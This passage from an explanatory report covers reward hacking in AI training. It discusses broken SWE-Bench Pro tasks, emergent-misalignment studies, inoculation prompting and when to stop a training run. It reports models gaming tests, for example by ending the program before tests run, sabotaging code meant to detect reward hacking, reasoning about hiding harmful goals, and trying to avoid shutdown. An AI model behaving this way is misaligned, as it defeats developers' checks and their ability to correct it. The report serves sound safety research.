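Leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model at 80.3% passes about 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 as sound, so it must pass at least 105 broken ones. In about 69 tasks, they considered the main fault to be tests that check too little. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 tasks with other faults, perhaps because it guessed the missing details or had seen the original solutions. According to The Decoder's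 *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

To check a particular gain, a developer only needs to audit the tasks that one model solved and the other failed, since the rest don't affect the difference in scores. In the earlier example with 400 coding tasks, reviewing the 60 such tasks would show whether the gain of 20 came from sound tasks. Reviewers should not know which model solved which task, or they may be stricter with one model.

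### What a hacked proxy can teach beyond the task

Learning to exploit a proxy can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *emergent misalignment*, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to worse behaviour in unrelated situations.

Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, tested this with harmless tricks. They wrote over a thousand examples in which an assistant exploits a stated scoring rule, and fine-tuned four models to imitate them. In one such task, the score for a thank-you note depends on how often it uses phrases such as "grateful", so the assistant fills the note with them. The trained models exploited scoring rules in new tasks and preferred less knowledgeable graders. The largest, GPT-4.1, also encouraged a user to poison her husband, described setting up a dictatorship and tried to avoid being shut down. The researchers call the evidence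 preliminary because the tasks were artificial and the models imitated written examples instead of discovering the tricks through reinforcement learning.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more realistic experiment in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tests, through synthetic documents or in its prompt. One trick was to end the program before the tests ran, so that it appeared to have passed. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its production models.

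The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour worsened on tests unrelated to the training. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about hiding harmful goals behind a friendly answer. Ordinary safety training on chat prompts made it behave well in chat, but it remained misaligned as an agent.

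Preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and *inoculation prompting* all helped. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but it no longer has to break a rule to do so, which may weaken the link between cheating and other bad behaviour. Adding a single line reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the model cheated over 99% of the time. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions work better if they strongly elicit the unwanted behaviour before training, so a developer can compare candidate instructions without a full training run.

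The main objection to Anthropic's experiment is that the researchers supplied the idea of cheating and selected environments that allowed it. The result therefore shows that cheating can lead to broader misalignment, but not how often it does in ordinary training. Replications have had mixed results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models from two families. The models learned to cheat in most settings, but misalignment was inconsistent and usually low. It appeared mostly in two tests, including one in which a model could frame a colleague. Inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit.

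Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used the model's prompt to describe the loopholes, then trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. Misalignment rose at about the time the model began to cheat. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, and inoculation prompting kept it close to the level in those runs. But the study used only one model and one environment.

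They also tried to prevent the spread by first training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model then described cheating favourably when asked, even when challenged. Yet after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A model's stated views about cheating therefore do not reliably predict how learning to cheat will change it.

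Standard safety tests can miss the spread too. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary chat and code with deliberate security flaws. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. With only 20% insecure code, the rate rose to 22.3% when the prompt resembled the training data by telling the model to format its answers as a Python string. Later training on 10,000 examples of good chat behaviour did not remove the problem. In models trained with an inoculation prompt, instructions of a similar form could trigger misalignment, even with the opposite meaning. The experiments all used supervised fine-tuning, so they do not show how common the problem is after reinforcement learning, but they give developers a good reason to include prompts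 that resemble the training tasks in their safety tests.

### Findings that should stop a training run

A gold score that rises more slowly than the proxy is normal and does not by itself justify stopping, whereas a clear fall does. The experiments suggest further reasons:

- **The model starts to pass impossible tasks, or reviewers confirm an exploit among its top-scoring outputs.** It is better to stop at the first confirmed cases than to wait until cheating is common. Jose and Stastny's runs lasted only 24 steps, and misalignment rose as cheating took hold, so checks every few hundred steps would have missed the change. The developer should fix the loophole and resume from a copy saved before the cheating began, since further training on good examples may only hide the damage.
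- **Misaligned behaviour rises above the level in the control run.** This is a reason to stop even if the gold score is still improving. The tests should include agent tasks and prompts that resemble the training data as well as ordinary chat.
- **The model fails a held-out requirement that concerns serious harm.** A second test on fresh examples can rule out chance. If the model fails again, the developer should stop without waiting for an estimate of the whole misalignment gap.
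- **The measured gain depends on how the developer counts cheating, or disappears when reviewers remove broken tasks.** Training should pause until the gold measure works again, because nobody can tell in the meantime whether the target is improving.
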